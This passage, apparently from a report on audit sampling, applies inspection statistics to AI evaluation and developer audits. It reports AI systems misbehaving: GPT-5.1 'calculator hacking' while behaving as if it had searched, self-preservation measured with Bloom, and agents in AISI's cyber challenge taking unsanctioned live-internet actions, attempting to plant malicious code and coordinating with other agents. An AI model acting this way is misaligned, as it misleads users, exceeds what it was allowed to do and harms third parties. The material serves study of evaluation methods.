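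If every entry in the second list has been copied into the first, m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁, so the first list appears complete however many accidents are missing. Kolomiiets points out that statistical models of dependence cannot correct this error, because they require genuinely separate lists. A regulator would make the same mistake if it entered a special team's findings in its main database and then measured how many of those findings the database contained.

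Matching is difficult because two inspectors may describe the same fault in different words. Kolomiiets checked 60 of the 3,441 pairs of records that his software had merged automatically and found no wrong merges. The 95 percent upper bound on the wrong-merge rate is 6.0 percent, higher than the 4.9 percent from the zero-findings formula because he used a two-sided interval. He did not measure how many duplicates the software had failed to merge. For capture–recapture, missed matches would matter just as much as wrong merges, because each one reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

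### Estimating unseen kinds of problem

A regulator may also want to know whether there are kinds of problem it has never encountered. Suppose inspectors record 50 findings at an airline and sort them into 20 kinds. Ten kinds occur once, five occur twice, and the other five account for the remaining 30 findings.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of findings. If an audit produces 50 findings and 10 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 10 / 50 = 20 percent. The reasoning is that if one of the 50 findings were removed at random, there would be a 10 in 50 chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 49. The next finding should be new about as often.

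An estimate by the statistician Anne Chao gives the number of kinds still unseen. If f₁ kinds occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the number that have not occurred is at least about

f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10

The airline therefore probably has at least 30 kinds of problem, of which inspectors have seen 20. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If a kind of problem occurs λ times on average, the chance that it never occurs is e^(−λ), the chance that it occurs once is λ × e^(−λ), and the chance that it occurs twice is λ² × e^(−λ) / 2. Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first. When some kinds are more common than others, the result is too low on average, which is why Chao's estimate is a minimum.

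Both estimates depend on how inspectors define a kind of finding. If they count a missing signature on a tool record and a missing signature on a training record as different kinds, more kinds will occur only once, and both estimates will rise. Misspelt or miscoded entries have the same effect. The estimates are also unreliable when there are few findings. If there are only four findings and each is of a different kind, the Good–Turing estimate is 100 percent, and Chao's formula divides by zero.

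Both estimates cover only unseen kinds of problems that the same inspectors could have found and recorded in the same way. The FAA's checklist for small airlines had no proper place to record corrosion on seaplanes, so corrosion could have been common without affecting either estimate.

### Which gaps each method finds

The methods fail in different ways, so a regulator can use one to check another. Coverage tables cost the least and should come first. A few random re-inspections should usually come next, because a low detection probability can make every other figure drawn from the records look too good.

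| Method | Gaps it can find | Gaps it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage table | Overdue, rare or incomplete inspections of listed items | Items missing from the list, and careless inspections marked complete |
| Comparison of sample and population | Groups that inspectors select too seldom | Selection by characteristics that nobody recorded |
| Finding rates with intervals and shrinkage | Areas with too few inspections to judge, or with unusually many findings | Areas where inspections detect little |
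| Special inspection team | Problems that the usual inspectors overlook or tolerate | Areas outside the team's programme |
| Random re-inspection of items that passed | Missed or unreported problems | Items that nobody inspected the first time |
| Comparison with incidents and outside ratings | Organisations with many incidents or poor ratings but few inspections | Hazards that have not yet caused an incident |
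| Capture–recapture | The number of problems that two teams missed | Problems that are hard for both teams to find |
| Good–Turing and Chao estimates | Rare kinds of problem that have not yet turned up | Kinds that inspectors cannot detect or record |

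## Sampling the behaviour of a learned system

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The main examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Auditors of a learned system have no equivalent of the list of hangars, manuals and training files from which an airline regulator can start. A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

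### What a single test covers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help someone write a fraudulent email. Each test combines the exact wording of the input, a task, a set of tools such as a web browser, the settings, a random seed and a version of the model. The settings include any safety filters, the instructions a business customer places before the conversation, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws.

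Forty tasks, 5 sets of tools, 4 settings and 3 versions make 2,400 combinations. Testing each combination ten times would take 24,000 runs, and ten runs without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 26 percent on that combination's failure rate.

Many evaluators run each input only once to save effort. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what a single run misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights. For each request, they first took one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then drew 10,000 random answers.

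| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and it can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63 percent of requests with only harmless answers would still get at least one flag in 10,000 answers. But even if every flag on Olmo's answers was false, the judge's error rate there was only about 2 in 100,000. False flags alone are therefore unlikely to account for the 74 percent, unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's answers.

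### Why no complete frame exists

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will send. The evaluator needs to sample the messages people will type after release, but these do not exist yet when the evaluator runs the tests. Logs of past conversations can serve as a sampling frame, but they contain only earlier messages, which may differ from those people send after release.

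Testing one example of each kind of request is a poor way to cover the gaps, because a small change of wording can change the result. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to an original request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million attempts. For a version that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28 percent of attempts.

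That was the worst of the 25 rewrites, so the typical shift is smaller. A few dozen attempts are enough to check the 28 percent figure, but 1 in 8 million is far too low to check by direct sampling. Still, a clean result for one wording is weak evidence about similar wordings. The zero-findings bound does not assume that similar items behave alike, so it remains valid for a defined set of wordings if the evaluator samples from that set at random.

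Results also go out of date with each new version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in use between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. No test of the earlier version could have measured how often the new one would do this. Estimates of unseen problems would not have covered it either, because such estimates describe only the version tested.

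Results from an earlier version are still a reasonable first guess for known faults. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, 9 changed in frequency by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The other 11 changed by more, and an evaluator who relied on the old figures would not have known which ones. Rates also changed while a single version was in use, possibly because OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. A version number alone may therefore not identify the system that an evaluator tested.

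### Fixed benchmarks and expert red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Its authors choose the cells once for everyone who uses it. The 313 harmful requests come from one such set, StrongREJECT. Every model gets the same questions, so a benchmark is good for comparing models. It leaves out whatever its authors did not think of and any use that became common after they wrote it. Developers can also train on published questions, which CleanScore tries to detect.

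Developers sometimes build a benchmark from past failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, is a set of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested how well this set predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. It predicted the right direction in 7 of 13 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, about as often as chance would. The sample is small, but there is good reason to expect a poor result. Prompts that made an old model fail can show whether developers fixed those failures, but a new model may fail on different prompts.

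In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model misbehave and change their approach as they learn from its answers. They can find faults that no fixed list contains. Like an inspector's finding rate in a judgement sample, their success rate cannot be converted into a failure rate for ordinary users, because they choose the cells by judgement.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 24 models from nine providers, combines scenarios written by specialists with scenarios generated by software. The specialists drew on documented incidents and their own red-teaming experience, and people reviewed every generated scenario before it was included. The scenarios scored lower for plausibility (3.86) than for clarity (4.35), partly because some were deliberate attacks that few users would attempt. Including such attacks is appropriate when searching for failures, but evaluators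 who want to estimate how often users encounter failures need a different sample.

### Automated auditing agents

Red-teaming takes a lot of expert time, so developers and researchers now use language models to do much of it. In Petri, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, an evaluator writes a short seed instruction, such as one to test whether the target model will deceive its user about a mistake. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and talks to the target over many turns, inventing the results of any tools the target uses. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it.

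Whoever writes the seed instructions chooses the broad cells, and the auditor model fills in the details. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed 32 of them, some because they were incompatible with the study's method and some because content filters blocked them, and then drew 50 at random from the other 149. This was sensible for a study of scenario realism, but in a safety audit it would matter more that the filters had removed some of the most dangerous topics.

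Repeated runs of a scenario add less information than the same number of independent conversations. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, ran 106 Petri scenarios three times each with different seeds, for about 318 conversations per model. If none of 318 independent conversations showed a problem, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.9 percent. If the three runs of a scenario always agreed, there would be only 106 independent results and the bound would be 2.8 percent. The actual bound would lie between these, depending on how much the repeated runs differ. *AuditBench* gave the 50 most worrying conversations to an investigating agent, which makes sense in a search, and did not use the conversations to estimate a rate.

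A related tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios from the definition of one behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used it to measure self-preservation, meaning actions that keep a model running or protect its goals against the wishes of its users or overseers. The researchers asked for 40 scenarios, got 36 valid ones, and used the same 36 for every model, which makes the comparison between models fairer. To measure noise, they audited one model three times and found a standard deviation of 0.216 in its average score. This figure covers only repeated runs of the same 36 scenarios. A fresh set of 36 might have changed the scores by more, and measuring that difference would require generating one.

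The auditor model also affects the detection probability. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. It also notes that researchers have begun to use Petri, which was first meant for exploration, to measure how often a behaviour occurs. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), these tools mostly invent scenarios that test for subtle misbehaviour and leave out users who openly want to do harm. Existing auditor models asked to play such a user may refuse or fail to draw out the harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* tries to address this with auditors that play malicious users in cases based on real events.

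### Samples of real usage

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not represent their behaviour in use. Sampling real conversations reduces this problem, and nobody has to invent the inputs. Williams and colleagues developed a way to use such a sample before a model's release. They take random conversations between users and the previous version, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and another automated check looks for new kinds. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the pre-release forecast.

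Across about 1.3 million conversations, this method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. It would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. It was less successful against the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous version. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better overall on the main statistical test. Among the categories that changed most, it was more accurate in 8 of 11. Its worst error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

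With this method, users' conversations determine which cells are sampled, and the developer decides which conversations to include. OpenAI's sample left out people who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, its programming tool. It also left out customers who build their own products on the model. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but the excluded traffic may include some of the riskiest uses. The method examines only the next answer in each conversation, so it can miss harm that develops over several turns. If a new model has an ability that the old one lacked, few of the old conversations will require it.

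Outside auditors have a harder problem because developers keep users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions for three GPT-5 versions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools) than for the other kinds. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

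An outside auditor with WildChat can therefore check ordinary chat fairly well but can barely check agents. Both authors work at OpenAI, and only OpenAI can compare the predictions with its private data, so the factor of three still needs confirmation from other developers.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by their misbehaviour on WildChat. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, since Petri looks for rare and serious misbehaviour while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Perhaps both methods measure a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possibility, that common, minor faults determine much of a model's overall Petri score. If so, an auditor concerned about one dangerous behaviour should look at the scores for that behaviour, because a good overall rank may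 be a poor guide to it.

### Estimating rare failures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares studying rare model failures to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft. In both cases, the failure rate per use is very low and the number of uses is very large. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

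The simplest method, direct sampling, is to run the model many times and count the failures. Liu and colleagues estimate that a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million runs. That would produce about ten failures on average, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate, and the other 999,990 runs would add almost nothing. A usage sample has the same weakness. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case.

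Importance sampling gets more out of each run by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues first build an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and add the difference while it writes, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They then draw answers from the unsafe version and average

h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

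over them. Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. This is the same correction as Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in five. If the ratio of the original model's probability to the unsafe version's is the same for every harmful answer, each one has a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones.

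In practice the ratio varies, and an answer that the unsafe version rarely writes can get a huge weight. To limit this, the researchers mix the unsafe version with the original, or let the original finish an answer that the unsafe version began. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answer, so it does not confirm the method's smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

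Liu and colleagues' method starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and copies the ones that seem to be heading towards failure, so it doesn't need a second model. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004. It cuts the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining weight of 0.98. If 10 of the 50 copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4 percent.

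The estimate is right on average even if the method's predictions of which answers look dangerous are poor, which only makes it less precise. An auditor can also change the definition of a failure afterwards and reuse the same answers. But the predictions rely on signals from inside the model, so this method too is mainly for auditors with privileged access.

Both methods estimate how often a given input leads to a failure. Finding the rare inputs that cause one is a separate problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion across many possible inputs. For the rarest failures, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers one, so it estimates their probability as zero. An auditor who reported this zero as a failure rate would be making the same mistake as a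 regulator who assumes an unvisited workshop is safe. The paper's proposed method approaches the failure through a series of easier stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. If there are six such steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the failure has a probability of 1 in a million.

### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

An evaluator can also estimate the risk from untested inputs by looking at how quickly the worst results worsen as she tests more inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few highest.

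Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The highest probability among them is 1 percent, or 10^−2, and the tenth highest is 0.1 percent, or 10^−3. The worst query in a typical hundred is therefore around 10^−3, and the worst in a thousand is around 10^−2. Testing ten times as many queries has reduced the exponent from 3 to 2, to two thirds of its former size. The forecast assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion:

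| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results instead of two. A query with probability p has a score of −ln(−ln p), and the method assumes that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

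Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all combinations of sample sizes. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the queries.

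A forecast based on ten results can change a lot if the evaluator draws a different set of queries. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same population as the tested ones, but users trying to misuse a model will look for better queries. The largest forecasts that Jones and colleagues could check for a single query covered 90,000 queries, while popular models receive billions. The straight line may continue that far, but no one has tested it.

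Angell and colleagues combined a similar extrapolation with their importance sampling. They used 30 percent of their rewritten requests to predict the worst results in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups.

### Sampling the system as it is used

A random sample of inputs can still give the wrong answer about a system whose outputs are used to choose among inputs. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove this for models that predict which of many designs will work best, such as which new material is worth making in a laboratory. The usual check compares the model's predictions with the truth for randomly chosen designs. But users have the model score a large pool of designs and make the one with the highest score,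 which may have come first because the model overrated it.

If the model badly overrates 1 percent of designs and users pick the design it rates highest out of 100, the chance of picking an overrated one can be up to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. It can also be zero if the overrated designs are poor ones that never reach the top. Ma and Zhao trained two models by the same method to predict which settings would work best for a classifier. In random checks, the first model overrated 24.7 percent of the candidates and the second 25.2 percent. When each model chose the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never picked an overrated one and the second always did.

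Ma and Zhao conclude that an audit must sample the system as people use it, not the underlying distribution of data. The auditor draws a pool of designs, has the model pick one, and checks only that design. About 300 such rounds without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model picks an overrated design less than 1 percent of the time. To guarantee the same result for pools of 100 from random checks alone, the auditor would have to show that the model overrates no more than 1 design in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean checks. Ma and Zhao add that the result applies only to the tested model, and no longer holds if someone retrains it or if the designs or the goal change.

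The proof covers models that rank designs, not conversations with a chatbot. It applies most directly to language models when a developer has one model write many answers and a second model pick the best. In that case, tests of single random answers would measure something users never see.

OpenAI's forecasts support the same conclusion for language models more broadly. Williams and colleagues separated the errors due to old conversations from those due to differences between the test environment and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, probably including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

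Such a copy is hardest to make for agents, because their tools read and change files, websites and databases. Testing an untried agent on live systems can do harm, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair in which the other was simulated. With the basic imitation, it chose the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. This test used only sessions by OpenAI's own staff for which the company had a full copy of the code, so it is weaker evidence about tools whose state nobody saved.

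### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report*, published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, a result that is easy to misread as a failure rate. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

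Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. The 95 percent interval, by the Wilson method, which suits small counts better than the Wald interval, is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But this interval accounts only for chance in independent runs of the same mixture of models under the same conditions. AISI's figures show how much the mixture matters:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate (95% interval) |
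|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11–35%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5–15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

If each of the seven models counted equally, the rate would be 3.4 percent. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it might have been around 21 percent. The 8 percent therefore depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model, and those run counts don't reflect how often people use each model.

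The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from one sustained line of activity. Because of this clustering, the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent runs would, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

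The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents had no instruction to keep away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. That may have made misconduct more likely, although some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

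AISI's sample contains no runs with the filters on or the internet off. Those conditions had an inclusion probability of zero, so no weighting of the 122 runs can estimate a rate for them. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Estimating that rate would require drawing tasks at random from those that people give to agents and running them with the usual tools and filters. The ten runs do prove that the behaviour is possible, which AISI had not expected.

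## Sampling an AI developer's safety process

An auditor of an AI developer's safety process samples decisions and records rather than the model's answers. Before AISI ran its cybersecurity challenge, for example, people decided which filters to switch off, whether to leave internet access on and what to tell the agents. An AI developer makes thousands of such decisions a year, and most of them leave a record.

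### What an auditor can sample

The table lists eight areas within an AI developer. For each, the last column gives a second source that may include items missing from the developer's own list.

| Area | One item to sample | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The assessment of one model version | Records of which models are running |
| Training decisions | The approval of one training run | Records of computing use |
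| Evaluation records | One test, with its settings and results | Logs from the testing servers |
| Security controls | One person's access to the model's weights | The access system's list of accounts |
| Incident logs | One incident, from first report to correction | Monitoring alerts and customer complaints |
| Internal deployments | One model that staff use, with its permissions | Records of which models are running |
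| Test environments | One environment's settings on one day | Cloud accounts and network records |
| Staff reports | One concern and the company's response | Confidential interviews with staff |

The second source matters because a procedure's paperwork omits the cases that bypassed the procedure. Suppose a developer requires a risk assessment before its staff may use a new model. It has 100 assessments on file, but its computing records show 120 models in use. If an auditor draws 30 assessments from the file, she can judge their quality, but she will miss the 20 models that have none. If she instead draws 30 models from the computing records and asks for the assessment of each, she can expect to find about five without one. The chance that all 30 have assessments is 0.2 percent.

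Some of these populations are too small to need sampling. A developer may start only a few large training runs in a year, so an auditor can examine every approval. Sampling is more useful for access permissions, minor updates and test logs, which can include thousands or millions of items.

Staff reports can direct an auditor to problems in any of the other areas. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a new Illinois law requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who file reports, and summarise the reports for officers and directors every quarter. An auditor could sample the reports and check what the company did about each. As with airlines' voluntary disclosures, the number of reports alone does not reliably show how many problems there are.

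### Testing design and operation

An auditor can test a procedure in two ways, much as the FAA separates design assessments from performance assessments. In a design test, she asks whether the procedure would control the risk if everyone followed it. A developer might require a safety review before it releases a model to customers but let its own staff use the model for months beforehand. Another might require new tests after any "substantial" change but let the team that made the change decide what counts as substantial. The auditor can find both faults by reading the procedure, and each affects every case the procedure covers.

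In an operation test, an auditor checks whether people followed the procedure in a sample of cases. For each model in her sample, she might check that the risk assessment exists, that it predates the model's first use, and that the person who approved it had the authority to do so. If 30 randomly chosen models out of 120 all pass, she can rule out ten or more failures among the 120 with 95 percent confidence, but she cannot rule out nine at that level.

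An auditor cannot tell from a signature whether an assessment was sound. To find out, she has to repeat some of the work, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's safety tests. If she chooses 20 tests at random from a long list and gets the company's result each time, she can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 14 percent of the tests on the list would fail to reproduce.

Auditors can test automated controls with fewer cases than manual ones. If the company's servers block any model from starting without an approval number, the auditor can try to start one without a number and then check who can change or bypass the rule. If the block works once, it will probably work in other cases as long as the software and its settings stay the same. The auditor needs more cases when a manager has to remember to ask for the approval, because the manager may ask one time and forget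 the next.

The auditor should also test a procedure's design before its operation, because if the design has a serious fault, a perfect result on the operation test shows only that staff follow an inadequate rule. She should draw the sample herself, preferably after the developer can no longer edit the records, because a developer that knows in advance which 30 files she will open can tidy them first.

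### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such audits. It covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would verify the developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate the developers' practices against company policies, the law and good industry practice. They would need secure access to non-public information to do this.

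The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. To check this list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This supports the list, but a database of reported incidents cannot show whether the list omits kinds of harm that nobody has reported.

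Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can still mislead people about the developer. A company might have its best-controlled public product audited while its staff use an internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness. The audited product may also have different settings from the one customers use, or the developer may change them a week later. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole, for example when a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat helps with pieces of it in several others. Strong safeguards on the public product also do little if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without them.

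Auditors would therefore look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including how the developer makes decisions and responds to incidents. Accounting for the hardware helps complete the sampling frame, because a developer that cannot say how it used a large block of computing time may have trained or run a model that is missing from the auditor's list.

How much an audit can establish depends on its AI Assurance Level (AAL). The cost figures are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

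| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
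| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

Substantial operation testing begins at AAL-2, where auditors examine release checklists and records of decisions, ask staff how decisions are made in practice, and repeat a sample of the company's evaluations. At AAL-1 they largely take the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 were feasible yet.

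Coverage at AAL-2 depends on the assumption that the sampled areas are representative of the rest. A random draw would make this assumption unnecessary for everything on the list being sampled. Brundage and colleagues propose random sampling of logs, but as a safeguard against selective disclosure at the highest levels. It would be worth using at AAL-2 as well, because drawing 60 decision records at random takes little more work than letting the company or the auditor pick them, and only the random draw supports an upper bound on the failure rate.

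The sampling design also includes how often to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving factors such as safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases when they happen, and monitoring software settings continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically if the conditions behind it changed. This would deal with outdated results, provided that the company and the auditor agree on which changes are large enough to count. Brundage and colleagues note that no such consensus exists yet.

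According to Brundage and colleagues, developers today can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, as well as what the assessor publishes. A developer that controls the scope can exclude an area entirely, giving it an inclusion probability of zero. If it controls the timing, it can correct problems before the auditor arrives. Control over publication biases the public record even if every assessment is honest. If a company commissions five assessments and publishes only the three favourable ones, readers will see no unfavourable results.

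To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, freedom for auditors to choose their methods and widen the audit's scope, and payment that does not depend on the result. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from having companies pay their auditors directly, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

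Nobody has yet shown that these proposals would prevent harm. Several of their authors work at organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from an audit requirement. Their account of existing practice is still valuable because few outsiders have seen these assessments from the inside. They found that at the end of 2025 most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user, and most assessments were one-off studies of models, with little attention to how the company was run.

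### Audits of how the parts work together

A model in use depends on other software, data sources, network connections and people. A system integration audit checks whether these parts work safely together. Aircraft makers have used such audits since the 1960s. Their audits have independent auditors and a recognised standard, and they test the whole system when a possible fault concerns all of it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review published in August, looked for equivalent audits in AI.

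Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing, including duplicates, and found 58 that treated integration as a central part of an audit. Of these, 38 proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one. Only 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, while 20 concerned healthcare. Nearly three quarters used internal auditing, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification.

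Even among the 58 documents, few assessed the three qualities that Davis and colleagues identified as specific to integration. Six assessed compatibility (whether the connections between parts work properly), five assessed completeness (whether a process has all the pieces it needs), and four assessed oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions). By contrast, 40 assessed technical performance. Some of the audits reported on a whole system after measuring only the model. One, for example, set out to audit systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the accuracy of the models.

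The worst gap was between companies that develop models and companies that build products on them. The product company's auditors can rarely examine how the model was made, and the model's developer may know little about the product. Davis and colleagues found that audits usually assessed the two sides separately. Only 15 of the 58 documents described direct involvement by outside suppliers. An audit at the drug company AstraZeneca found that reliance on suppliers for models and training data limited what the company and its auditors could check.

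These figures count published documents, so they don't measure the share of AI systems that get an integration audit. The review searched academic databases in November 2024, so it missed confidential audits inside companies and everything published since. Many of the 4,259 documents were also irrelevant. The review is stronger evidence that the methods are immature than that nobody uses them.

### What the rules require

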